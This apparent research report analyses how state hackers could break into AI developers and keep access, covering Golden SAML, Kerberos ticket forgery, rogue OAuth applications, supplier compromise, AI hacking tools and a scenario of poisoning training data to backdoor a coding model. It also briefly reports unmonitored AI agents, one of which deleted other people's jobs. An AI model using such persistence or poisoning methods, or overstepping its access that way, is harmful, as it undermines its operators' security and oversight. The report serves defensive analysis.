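| Criminal hunt for an unreleased Claude model, 2025–26 | No known link | Not Anthropic's, though an AI vendor lost its keys | None |
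| Cathedral's intrusion, 2026 | No | Yes, business systems | None |

Two large companies that develop AI have disclosed state-linked break-ins to their wider networks. Google announced in January 2010 that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property, and Microsoft announced in January 2024 that Russian state hackers had been reading senior staff's email since November 2023. These cases show that a company can detect and disclose a state intrusion, but neither announcement described an intrusion into AI research.

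No AI lab has made a similar announcement, but how reassuring that is depends on whether a lab would have found the intruder and told anyone. Labs have a mixed record on disclosure. OpenAI kept quiet about the breach of its forum for more than a year, until journalists found out, but Anthropic has volunteered a good deal of embarrassing information in its risk report.

Two known monitoring failures at Anthropic give some reason to doubt that it would detect an intrusion. For eleven months, traffic from its data-labelling vendors ran without the biology filters, and the setting that turned them off also stopped the system from recording what they would have caught. In another case, an employee's AI agents ran unmonitored on a cluster with very sensitive resources. According to ai.rud.is, the company discovered them only because one agent deleted a large number of other people's jobs. A careful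 intruder would avoid such a visible disruption. However, both cases were failures to monitor AI systems and their users, and the company has other tools for catching hackers.

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that some state has a foothold in a particular lab. If such a foothold would have had a one-in-five chance of becoming public by now, the lack of public reports should lower the estimate only to about 44 percent (0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5)). If the chance of publicity was four in five, the estimate should fall to about 17 percent. The 44 percent figure is more realistic if top-tier state attacks become public as rarely as RAND's experts said.

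## What does early access give an intruder before any valuable model exists?

An intruder who gets into an AI developer's network before the company has trained a valuable model can take passwords, training methods and inside knowledge that make it easier to steal a model later. Most of these lose value over time, and AI hacking tools are changing how much early access is worth.

Outsiders may not know when a company first has a valuable model. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, argues that the models most worth stealing are those a company is still testing or uses only for its own research. An intruder who could read internal test results would know before the public when such a model existed. The article warns that Chinese hackers could learn more about these models than American officials know.

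### What the intruder can collect

An early intruder can learn how the network is laid out and who runs it, including which servers store training runs, who approves access to them, which suppliers can log in remotely and which machines nobody monitors. Knowing this saves time later, when any mistake in reaching the weights might set off an alarm. Stolen files can also reveal a lot. Anthropic describes how hackers linked to the Russian state group Midnight Blizzard stole a software kit for a drone's vision system. In several days of analysis, they worked out the product's design, parts and suppliers, and found details of a product the maker had not announced.

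Stolen credentials let the intruder return posing as a legitimate user. In one criminal case that Anthropic investigated, the hackers used a single developer's token, a code that lets software log in, to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Signing keys, which a company uses to certify that a program or a login is genuine, are rarer and more powerful. A thief with one can forge either, in some cases even after every employee has changed passwords.

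The intruder can also take source code and training methods, which are valuable immediately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide these "algorithmic insights" into methods for training a model, for improving it after the main training, and for running it more cheaply or getting better answers from it. Their example of the second kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. Anyone who stole that technique before it was published would have had a head start in making their own language models more useful.

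Such a head start may not last long. The same researchers cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If the trend continued for three years, or four and a half halvings, a training recipe stolen today would then need about 23 times (2^4.5) as much computing power as the best recipe available to produce an equally good model. Because a stolen recipe goes out of date quickly, the thief has a reason to stay in the network and collect the improvements.

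RAND has a separate scale for protecting methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), based on the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for protecting model weights. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly good ordinary security. ISL3 adds formal classification of sensitive information, a programme to detect disloyal staff, a segmented network, and checks on suppliers. At ISL4 and ISL5, researchers would work in isolated facilities shielded against electronic eavesdropping, undergo government-standard vetting, and accept limits on their travel and communications. From ISL2 upwards, the levels rely increasingly on compartmentalisation, so fewer machines hold each secret and fewer people know the whole method.

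A developer can choose different security levels for its weights and its methods. RAND's example is a company that protects its weights at level 4 but its methods only at ISL2, because it expects thieves to prefer the weights. ISL2 is meant to stop opportunistic professionals, so a state agency could probably take that company's methods long before the company had trained the model.

The intruder may also find plans for the weight enclave, an isolated network segment where many developers would keep the weights of their most dangerous model and the few systems that need them. Developers probably have to design the enclave years before the model exists, because such measures take so long. If the planners work on the everyday network, an intruder could learn which suppliers will provide the equipment, who will have access and which outside connections will remain. No public case involves the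 theft of such plans from an AI developer, though the electrical diagrams that Volt Typhoon took served a similar purpose. A company can reduce this risk fairly cheaply by keeping the plans on separate computers from the start.

An intelligence service can use mailboxes, chat logs and personnel files to choose whom to recruit. These may show who is in debt, has quarrelled with a manager, or has relatives in a country where the service can threaten them. The twenty experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence, such as recruiting employees or drawing them out in conversation, as highly feasible for attackers at every level. A recruit could later carry a secret out of an enclave that the hackers cannot reach.

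Finally, the intruder can use early access to tamper with a model that has not yet been trained. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They describe a hypothetical case in which Chinese hackers phish engineers at an AI company and gain lasting access to its internal systems. The hackers study the filters that remove bad data before training, then fill public code repositories with data designed to pass them. The company collects this data for its next coding model, which then writes subtly insecure code whenever it recognises an American software project.

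In this scenario the hackers use their access only to read. The harmful data comes from the public internet, so evicting them after they had studied the filters would not remove it. Banerjee and Aarne support the feasibility of such an attack by citing research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to give models of various sizes a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model probably has. A company might also change its filters before the next training run. The attackers would still have to act before that run, so a quick break-in after training would be too late.

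### Why access decays

Footholds stop working for ordinary reasons, even when nobody suspects an intruder. An employee leaves and the company closes the account. Engineers replace the server that held an implant. Administrators replace passwords and keys on a schedule, or move a service to a cloud provider with a different login system.

AI developers probably make such changes faster than the utilities where Volt Typhoon kept access for five years. They hire quickly, add computing sites and rewrite much of their software. Growth also brings new accounts and suppliers for an intruder to exploit, so an intruder may get into a fast-changing company easily but struggle to keep access.

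Stolen knowledge lasts differently from access:

| What the intruder has | What makes it useless | Does it survive a move to a new network? |
|---|---|---|
| Map of the systems | New hardware, cloud migration | Mostly not |
| Passwords and tokens | Rotation, staff departures | Only if the company keeps the same ones |
| Signing keys | Replacing the key everywhere that trusts it | Only if the company keeps the key |
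| Training methods | Publication, independent discovery, better methods | Yes |
| Plans for the enclave | A new design | Yes, if the company follows them |
| Knowledge of staff, or a recruit | Resignations, changes of role | Yes |
| Altered code or training data | Review, better filters, a fresh copy | Yes, if the company brings it along |

Suppose, as an invented example, that a foothold has a 50 percent chance of surviving each year. Its chance of lasting three years is 0.5^3, or 12.5 percent. If an intruder has ten such footholds and they fail independently, the chance that all ten disappear within three years is 0.875^10, or about 26 percent, so the chance that at least one survives is about 74 percent.

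This assumes that the intruder never replaces a lost foothold. If the intruder returns each year and uses the surviving footholds to bring the number back to ten, access ends only when all ten fail in the same year. The chance of that is one in 1,024 each year, so the chance of keeping access for three years is about 99.7 percent. Each visit gives the defenders another chance to notice something, but the benefit of replacing lost footholds helps explain why Volt Typhoon kept going back to steal the same password databases.

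Both results assume that footholds fail independently, but all ten can disappear on the same day if the company rebuilds on new machines with new accounts and carries over nothing compromised. If there is a 30 percent chance of such a rebuild within the three years, the intruder who never replaces footholds has about a 52 percent chance of keeping at least one (0.7 × 0.74), and even a thousand footholds could not raise that above 70 percent. A smaller event can have a similar effect, such as a security team learning to recognise one implant and deleting every copy. If every loss came from an event that removed all the footholds at once, ten would be no better than one, and the chance would fall back to 12.5 percent.

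An intelligence service could protect itself against one company's rebuild by placing a foothold in each of ten companies. It would then have a 74 percent chance of still being inside at least one of them after three years, but only a 12.5 percent chance of still being inside the company that builds the dangerous model.

### Does AI-driven hacking make early entry pointless?

If a state can break into almost any network in an afternoon, it has little reason to maintain a foothold for three years before the model exists. Two pieces of evidence from late 2026 suggest that parts of a break-in are becoming this fast and easy.

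The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, built a test called Zero Energy that simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as the institute's hardest such test so far, with no deliberately planted way in. The company's office, management and research systems had separate login domains, and administrators used a dedicated workstation. The models started from a machine that could reach the network but had no credentials for it, and they had to take control of the research domain.

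OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on a test network that AISI had spent five months building. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

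The simulation favoured the attacker. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, and that no security team was there to respond to alarms, though the machines ran automated protection. AISI had also turned off some Windows defences that did not work well in the simulation. Unlike most company networks today, the network was small and had no real users or cloud login service.

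AISI also misconfigured the router, which let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and reach protected servers without first breaking into a machine on the edge. This put them in much the same position as an intruder with a basic foothold. The test therefore provides little evidence about how hard it is to get into a company, but good evidence that going from a basic foothold to control of the research systems can take less than a day if nobody is watching. That used to take an intruder months of quiet work, which was one reason to break in early.

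The other piece of evidence is Artex, an AI hacking tool. A Chinese engineer released it in August 2026 for defensive use, but hackers soon adapted it. It directs other companies' AI models through the stages of an attack and has no model of its own. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) quotes the FBI's finding that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The developer later withdrew the code, but copies still circulate.

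American officials think Artex was used in the suspected Chinese breaches at the CIA and FBI. According to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), the CIA system was an unclassified one that several spy agencies use to analyse public information, although a Jerusalem Post headline referred to classified systems. The hackers probably also got into the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces share. Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, writes that the importance of the breaches was unclear and that Artex typically launches many attacks on known flaws its targets have not fixed. These cases show that even important agencies leave such flaws open, but not that Artex could get into a well-maintained network.

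Speed may also make an intruder easier to catch. Joe Lin, who runs the American offensive hacking company Twenty, said that users of AI hacking tools give up stealth and depth for speed. Amazon executives partly disagree. They say attackers can move quickly and still blend in, even when the tools leave recognisable traces, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*. The one available measurement supports Lin. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, the model scored 100 percent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52 percent on evading detection, up from 51 percent. It also failed against fully hardened targets.

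Defenders are also getting better, at least at repairing software. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that AI helps people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The makers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had fixed more than a thousand in one month. If this continues, a state that plans to break in through a software flaw in 2029 may find few left. Access through a stolen signing key or a recruited employee does not depend on such flaws, so a foothold of that kind gained early could become scarce and valuable.

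That holds only if defenders get better at keeping intruders out than at finding those already inside. AI that can read every login record might also expose a five-year-old foothold. For now, attackers seem to be gaining more from AI. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, believes defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

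AI also makes footholds easier to keep. The hackers linked to Midnight Blizzard used AI agents to check whether security products had detected their implants, and to rewrite and redeploy any that had been caught. They also automated the registration of their own devices in victims' login systems. Anthropic concludes that such attackers can, at least in theory, get around new detections faster than defenders produce them. In the ten-foothold example, yearly replacement raised the odds to 99.7 percent, and software can do that work with little effort from the intruder. Early access could therefore be worth keeping even if it lost much of its value.

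The value of early access depends mainly on how the developer will protect its dangerous model. If the company still has unfixed flaws and nobody watching for intruders when the model is ready, a state can break in then without having prepared. If the company has built an enclave that keeps out fast, noisy attacks, the state will want a stolen key, a recruited insider or a copy of the plans, all of which are easier to get beforehand. States therefore have more reason to break in early if the developer will keep its promise to strengthen security later.

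## How do intruders keep access after passwords are changed?

A company that discovers an intruder usually starts by changing passwords. This stops anyone who depends on a stolen password, but skilled intruders often have another way in by then. They may have copied the key that the company's login system uses to certify employees' identities, or given an application of their own permission to read company data. Neither method depends on a password, so both can survive a company-wide reset.

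### How single sign-on works

With single sign-on, an employee logs in once to a central system, and that system vouches for the employee to every other service the company uses. Reiner (2017), in *Golden SAML*, describes the exchange under SAML, a widely used standard:

1. The employee opens a service, such as the control panel of a cloud provider.
2. The service redirects the employee's browser to the company's sign-on system.
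3. The sign-on system checks the password and any second factor, such as a code from a phone. It then writes a short statement of who the employee is and signs it.
4. The browser carries the statement back to the service, which checks the signature and lets the employee in.

The sign-on system signs each statement with a private key, and the service checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. The service never sees the password and usually doesn't ask the sign-on system whether it issued the statement. Anyone who copies the private key can therefore write a statement naming any employee, sign it and log in as that person.

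### Golden SAML

Reiner, a researcher at the security firm CyberArk, named this kind of forgery Golden SAML. The forger can choose the user, the permissions and the expiry date, and can create the forgery on any computer. Resetting the user's password doesn't stop the forger because the forged login doesn't use one.

Multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity, usually fails as well. The sign-on system checks the second factor before it signs, so a forger can write that the check took place. A service can instead demand a second factor itself. *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, notes that Microsoft's cloud login service, Entra ID, has a setting for this.

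To copy the key, an intruder needs control of the sign-on server or the account that runs it, so Golden SAML is a way to stay in a network the intruder has already entered. The theft may leave a record of the key being exported, but using the key afterwards leaves much fainter traces. In *The ‘Ghost’ in the Database*, a report from Google's security consultants at Mandiant, Mathew (2026) explains that Entra ID records an accepted forgery as an ordinary login. To spot it, defenders have to compare those records with the sign-on server's own, which will show no matching login.

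The remedy is to replace the signing key. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends doing this every year, and twice in quick succession after a suspected theft, because a single replacement can leave the old key in use.

Even then, an intruder who still controls the server that holds the key may be able to steal the new one. When Mandiant's consultants tested one company's defences, they found that its staff had turned off automatic key replacement and changed the key by hand. The first key the consultants recovered was an old one that Entra ID rejected. But they had full control of the server, so they found the current key there too and used it to log in as an administrator of the company's whole Microsoft cloud environment.

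### Forged logins in the SolarWinds campaign

Russia's foreign intelligence service used forged logins in a spying campaign that became public in December 2020. The hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to network management software from the American company SolarWinds. *Broken trust* (Herr, Loomis and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 18,000 organisations received the update, but the hackers spied on only a little over a hundred, including nine US government agencies. In nearly every case they moved through the victim's systems by abusing Microsoft's identity products, mainly to get email. Up to 30 percent of the break-ins did not involve SolarWinds software.

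These figures cover several kinds of abuse, so they do not show how many victims faced forged logins. Microsoft (2020) described hackers stealing a signing key and using it to impersonate any user, including those with the most privileges. The National Security Agency's advisory *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) adds that some hackers had created their own keys or a fake sign-on system. The agency's longer advisory, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *NSA on Authentication Hacks (Related to SolarWinds Breach)*, says attackers have forged SAML logins since at least 2017 and warns that many groups besides states could be using the technique.

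A fake sign-on system works because each cloud service keeps a list of the sign-on systems whose statements it accepts. An intruder with enough administrative rights can add an entry, called a federation trust, for a system whose private key they already hold. Neither resetting passwords nor replacing the company's real key affects that entry.

An added trust should be easier to find than a copied key because it stays visible in the settings. CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments* says such changes are uncommon and defenders should investigate them. But if an intruder added a trust two years ago, the company might find the entry and be unable to tell how it got there, because the audit logs may be gone. When CISA wrote, Microsoft's standard licences kept those logs for 90 days and its more expensive ones for a year, and upgrading did not restore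 older records.

### The key stolen from Microsoft

An intruder can also forge logins with a key belonging to the victim's cloud provider. In May and June 2023, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts, using login tokens it had signed with one of Microsoft's keys. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that included industry experts, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

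Microsoft created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after a major outage that the process had contributed to. It had no system to warn staff about old keys that still worked. A separate flaw made its business email service accept tokens signed with the consumer key. These mistakes let the hackers open almost any mailbox on the service, and they took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

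The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department had paid for extra logs and written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert had produced false alarms before, and this activity could have passed for normal, but the department investigated anyway. Microsoft cancelled the key in late June and almost immediately saw the hackers trying to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing.

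Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, but nobody has established when or how the hackers got the key. Microsoft suspects a connection with an earlier break-in, although the Cyber Safety Review Board found no direct evidence linking the two. Storm-0558 had compromised a device belonging to an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a telecommunications software company that Microsoft bought in April 2020. Microsoft then gave the engineer a corporate login, which the engineer used on the same device. Between April and August 2021 the hackers were inside Microsoft's corporate network, where they looked for information about its identity systems.

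If the intruders took the key then, they had it for almost two years before its first known use. That would be the closest public parallel to a credential stolen early and saved for a valuable target. But they could also have stolen it later, or used it earlier without anyone noticing, since Microsoft's standard logs went back only 30 days.

The break-in at Affirmed is relevant to AI developers whichever explanation is right. Microsoft believes the hackers chose the engineer for expertise in 5G mobile networks. The acquisition then gave hackers who had broken into a small company a way into one of the largest software companies in the world. An AI developer that buys a start-up could likewise bring in an intruder, even one who never expected to reach it.

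### Applications with their own access

OAuth is the standard behind the screen where you let, for example, a scheduling tool read your calendar. If you agree, the calendar service gives the tool an access token, so the tool never needs your password. This token normally expires fairly soon, but the tool may also get a longer-lasting refresh token that it can exchange for new access tokens. A company's administrators can also approve an application for everyone. The application can then log in with its own secret, even when no employee is using the application.

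An intruder whose account can approve applications can register a malicious one and approve it. An intruder who can change existing applications can add a second secret to one that the company already uses. Both methods keep working after staff reset every password, and a second factor does not help because no person is logging in. CISA saw the SolarWinds hackers add secrets to existing applications. Sometimes they seem to have created a new application, used it to alter another and then deleted it, which made the change harder to trace.

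The same Russian service, also known as Midnight Blizzard, later used rogue applications to read the email of Microsoft's senior staff. In late 2023, the hackers began trying a few likely passwords on a small number of accounts, slowly and through home internet connections, until they got into an old test account that had no multi-factor login. From there they took over an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment.

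Microsoft says the hackers then created more applications and a new user account to approve them. They used the old test application to give the new ones access to corporate mailboxes. By then, closing the original test account would not have removed the hackers.

Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024. In March it disclosed that the hackers had also reached some of its source code and internal systems. It said its current rules would require multi-factor login if the same team set up the test environment today. That is probably true, but the hackers got in through a test environment that predated those rules. AI developers are younger than Microsoft and have fewer neglected test systems, but a company that sets up and abandons experiments every week can accumulate them quickly.

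Tokens stolen from one supplier can give intruders access to many companies at once. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes thieves doing this between 8 and 18 August 2025. Salesloft Drift is an AI chat tool for sales teams that connects to Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records. The thieves used Drift's tokens to export those records. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to CyberScoop.

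The thieves seem to have wanted the records mainly for the credentials in them, since they searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other cloud services. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce, but any keys the thieves had already found in the data would still have worked. Google later found that the thieves had also used Drift's tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and it told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

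Google has not publicly tied the thieves to a state, and they worked faster and more widely than a patient intruder would. However, a state service could use stolen keys of this kind to gain access that is harder to detect, and a victim that cancelled only the Drift tokens would wrongly think the incident was over.

By 2026, criminals were using AI to steal tokens. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes how affiliates of the group ShinyHunters extracted more than 2,100 Microsoft cloud tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. At that speed, thieves may be able to use a stolen token before it expires and set up longer-lasting access in that time.

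### Forged tickets in Active Directory

Many companies manage the users and computers on their office networks with Microsoft's Active Directory, which usually handles logins through a method called Kerberos. When an employee logs in, a domain controller issues a ticket that is normally valid for ten hours. The employee's computer presents this ticket to get another one for each server it needs to use. The domain controller encrypts the login ticket with a secret belonging to KRBTGT, a built-in account that no person uses. An intruder who has that secret can forge a login ticket for any user, known as a Golden Ticket.

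The KRBTGT password is stored in the database of scrambled passwords that Volt Typhoon repeatedly copied from its victims. Intruders normally have to crack a scrambled password to learn the original, but they can forge Golden Tickets with the scrambled KRBTGT password without cracking it. One copy of the database therefore lets them forge tickets until the company changes that password. They still need a way to reach the network, such as an implant, to use the tickets.

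A forged ticket may show up as a request to use a server without a matching earlier login. It is easier to spot if the forger is careless and keeps the default settings of one popular hacking tool, which makes tickets valid for ten years. A careful forger copies the network's normal settings, so the Australian Signals Directorate advises changing the KRBTGT password after any suspected compromise, whether or not defenders have found a forged ticket. Defenders have to change it twice because domain controllers also store the previous password to avoid disrupting users, and they must leave enough time between changes for the first to reach every controller. A full recovery may require a new domain, since an intruder who has stolen the database also has the secrets of every other account.

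A Silver Ticket is a forged ticket for a single server. The intruder makes it with the scrambled password of that server, or of an account that runs a service on it. It gives less access, but the login bypasses the domain controller, so the only record is on the server itself, which fewer companies check. Changing the KRBTGT password does not stop a Silver Ticket from working.

Computers in Active Directory are supposed to change their passwords every 30 days. But each computer starts the change itself, and the domain does not block computers that fail to do so. An intruder who stops a computer from changing its password can keep using it indefinitely.

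| What the intruder has | What it takes to get it | What may reveal it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied signing key (Golden SAML) | Control of the sign-on server or its account | A record of a key export, or logins with no match on the sign-on server | Replacing the key twice, once the server is clean |
| Added federation trust | Administrative rights over sign-on settings | An unfamiliar sign-on system in the settings | Deleting the entry |
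| Rogue or hijacked application | An account that can approve or change applications | Unknown applications, extra secrets, unusual access to mailboxes | Deleting the application or extra secret and cancelling its tokens |
| Golden Ticket | The KRBTGT secret | Server requests with no earlier login | Changing the KRBTGT password twice, and perhaps building a new domain |
| Silver Ticket | The scrambled password of a server or service account | Odd logins on the server itself | Changing that password |

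Each remedy in the table removes only one kind of access. After a company finds a forged ticket and changes the KRBTGT password, an intruder's application may still be reading its email. AI developers that have always relied on cloud services may use Active Directory very little, in which case signing keys and applications probably matter more to them than tickets.

### Which defences work, and where they stop

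The most direct protection against key theft is a hardware security module, a device that signs statements without releasing the key. Mathew recommends one for sign-on servers. The module prevents an intruder from taking the key and using it after losing control of the server. While still in control, the intruder may be able to use the module to sign false statements, and could still add another trusted sign-on system. The Cyber Safety Review Board accepts that such modules may be impractical in some very large systems, and recommends that those systems isolate their keys in other ways.

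These modules differ from the hardware security keys that companies such as Anthropic use for employee logins. An employee's key proves identity to the sign-on system, so it protects strongly against phishing but not against a forged statement from the sign-on system. Anthropic requires cloud administrators to log in every hour, which limits how long a stolen session is useful, but someone with the signing key could forge a new login each time.

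Replacing keys often limits how long a stolen key is useful. If a company replaces its key once a year, a thief who steals it on a random day can use it for six months on average. With monthly replacement, which the board gives as an example, the average falls to about 15 days. To keep forging logins for three years, the thief would have to steal a new key about three times with yearly replacement and 36 times with monthly replacement, risking discovery each time. Frequent replacement helps much less if the thief has an implant on the server that can send out each new key automatically.

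Even when tokens are short-lived, a thief who also has the refresh token or the application's own secret can keep getting new ones. Google redesigned its login system after hackers broke into its network in 2009, and now records as many of the tokens it issues as possible in a database. A forged token has no entry there, so Google can reject it even if the signature is valid. The board notes that this does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's login. It also would not stop an intruder who tricks the system into issuing a real token.

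To guard against rogue applications, a company needs to list every application that can access its data, what each can read, and who still needs it. Microsoft recommends looking hardest at applications that have high privileges but no known owner or current use. Such a review might have caught the old test application. It would be less likely to catch a secret added to a familiar application unless it also checked secrets, and Drift would have passed the review because its customers had approved it. Companies therefore also have to monitor what approved applications do, as the State Department monitored its mailboxes.

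Some companies have a cloud provider handle sign-on instead of running their own server. Mathew notes that this rules out the particular attack Mandiant carried out. But the company then depends on the provider's keys, and Microsoft has lost one of its keys. In 2024 Semperis, a security firm, described a variant of Golden SAML called Silver SAML, which targets applications such as Salesforce that rely on a cloud provider for logins. According to a report carried by Vulners, a security database, Silver SAML can succeed even where a company has protected itself against Golden SAML.

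A company can give its most sensitive systems a separate identity system, with its own accounts and administrators, so that a forged login from the office doesn't work there. The separation has to be complete. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a trust between two Active Directory domains is not a security boundary, even if it is meant to be one-way, because an intruder can get around it. Microsoft's test environment was separate from its corporate one except for the permissions of a forgotten application.

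New accounts also offer little protection if people use them on compromised machines. After the engineer from Affirmed Networks received a new Microsoft login, the hackers captured a token from the engineer's old device and used it to enter Microsoft's network. An AI developer that creates a separate identity system for its model weights would have to issue new laptops too.

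## How do attackers arrive through vendors and service providers?

Attackers can get into a company that guards its own logins well by first breaking into a supplier that has access to many customers' networks or sends them software. Chinese hackers did this in the Cloud Hopper campaign, through firms that run other companies' computers. Russia's foreign intelligence service did it through a SolarWinds software update.

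### Why a supplier is worth holding for years

A managed service provider looks after other companies' computers remotely. Its staff have administrator rights on the customers' machines, usually all the time, because a server can fail at any hour. Anyone who steals the staff's credentials gets the same rights. When the thief logs in to a customer's network, the login looks like an expected connection from the provider.

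*Operation Cloud Hopper* (PwC UK and BAE Systems, 2017) estimates that hackers inside one service provider could move on to thousands of other victims. Those hackers don't have to predict which customer will matter. In the earlier example, an intelligence service that spread its footholds across ten AI companies had only a 12.5 percent chance of still being inside the right one. If all ten used the same provider, the intelligence service could concentrate on keeping its access there and enter whichever company succeeded. It could also reach customers that signed up later, including companies that did not exist when it broke in.

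Each customer that an intruder attacks through a supplier has its own defenders, and any of them might trace the attack back to the supplier. An intruder who wants to keep access to the supplier for years therefore has a reason to leave most of its customers alone.

### Operation Cloud Hopper

APT10, the best-known group behind Cloud Hopper, has been active since at least 2009. PwC UK and BAE Systems began helping its victims in late 2016 and concluded that the group had probably been attacking service providers since 2014.

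The hackers often began with an email that tricked a provider's employee into installing malware or revealing a password. They stole administrators' credentials and searched the provider's network for jump servers, the machines that connect it to customers' networks. From there they logged in to a customer's network, looked for interesting files and compressed them into archives, which they often hid in the Recycle Bin. They then copied the archives to the provider's network or another victim's and collected them from there. The customer's defences might detect only data going to a trusted supplier.

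To keep their access, the hackers put malware on both the most powerful servers and unimportant machines that administrators rarely checked. They kept updating the malware.

PwC UK and BAE Systems thought the group was Chinese partly because its working day matched office hours in China, including a two-hour midday break. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with hacking in association with a regional bureau of China's Ministry of State Security. According to the indictment, summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*, the campaign against providers began in about 2014 and had victims in at least 12 countries. These are allegations, and China denied any involvement.

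Neither document names the providers. A Reuters investigation based on 30 interviews and internal company documents, *Inside the West's failed fight against China's 'Cloud Hopper' hackers* (Stubbs, Menn and Bing, 2019), identified eight: Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), IBM, Fujitsu, Tata Consultancy Services, NTT Data, Dimension Data, Computer Sciences Corporation and DXC Technology. Their affected customers included the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson, the travel booking company Sabre and Huntington Ingalls, which builds nuclear submarines for the US Navy. The trade publication Computing, citing the Wall Street Journal, named two more providers, CGI and Tieto, and other customers, including Rio Tinto, Deutsche Bank and GlaxoSmithKline.

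It is much less clear what the hackers took. Huntington Ingalls said it was confident it had lost no data through HPE or DXC, and Sabre said it had lost no travellers' data. Ericsson could not always tell what the hackers were looking for. Sometimes they seemed to want project schedules, and once they went after product manuals, some of which were already public. One person told Reuters that some of the intruders behaved like "drunken burglars". The provider's access apparently got even clumsy hackers into well-defended companies.

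### Why Hewlett Packard could not get the hackers out

HPE's predecessor, Hewlett Packard, found malicious code on one of its servers in 2012. Outside experts traced infections back to at least January 2010. The company's security staff tracked the hackers and then removed every known foothold at once, so that the hackers could not use one to replace another. The hackers came back, and this cycle continued for at least five years.

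Stubbs and colleagues report that the hackers would grab large amounts of data before a planned eviction, which suggests that they sometimes knew it was coming. They also repeatedly stole whole directories of credentials, which let them impersonate hundreds of employees. Removing every implant would not have kept them out if some of those credentials still worked.

In late 2016, an internal presentation reported up to 122 compromised systems that HPE managed and another 102 that it was about to transfer to DXC, the company formed from HPE's services business and Computer Sciences Corporation. The reorganisation could have carried the attackers' access into the new company, much as Microsoft's purchase of Affirmed Networks gave hackers a way into Microsoft.

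Customers could not solve the problem alone. Suspected Chinese hackers broke into Ericsson five times between 2014 and 2017. Ericsson fought off a wave of attacks in 2015, but found the hackers back in its network in September 2016. This time, in a response code-named "Pinot Noir", its security staff could see that the hackers had come in through its connection to HPE, a supplier. The hackers could return as long as they controlled HPE's systems, however well Ericsson cleaned its own machines.

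Many customers knew less than Ericsson did. Former HPE employees told Reuters that managers had restricted the investigation at Sabre and cautioned them against telling Sabre everything. According to Computing, HPE told customers that their networks were clear but failed to notice the hackers re-entering them. HPE said it had worked diligently to protect its customers. Jeanette Manfra, an American cybersecurity official, said the government had asked providers to warn their customers but could not force them to.

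The Cloud Hopper campaign is good evidence that a state can keep returning to a supplier for years and use it to reach the supplier's customers. It is weaker evidence that a state will hold access and wait for something worth stealing, because the hackers were stealing from those customers throughout.

### The SolarWinds update

The hackers altered a SolarWinds program called Orion. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* at first dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019, and Krebs on Security (2021) gives the exact date as 4 September. Four months after *New Findings*, SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* said the hackers had been inside for at least nine months before an October 2019 test.

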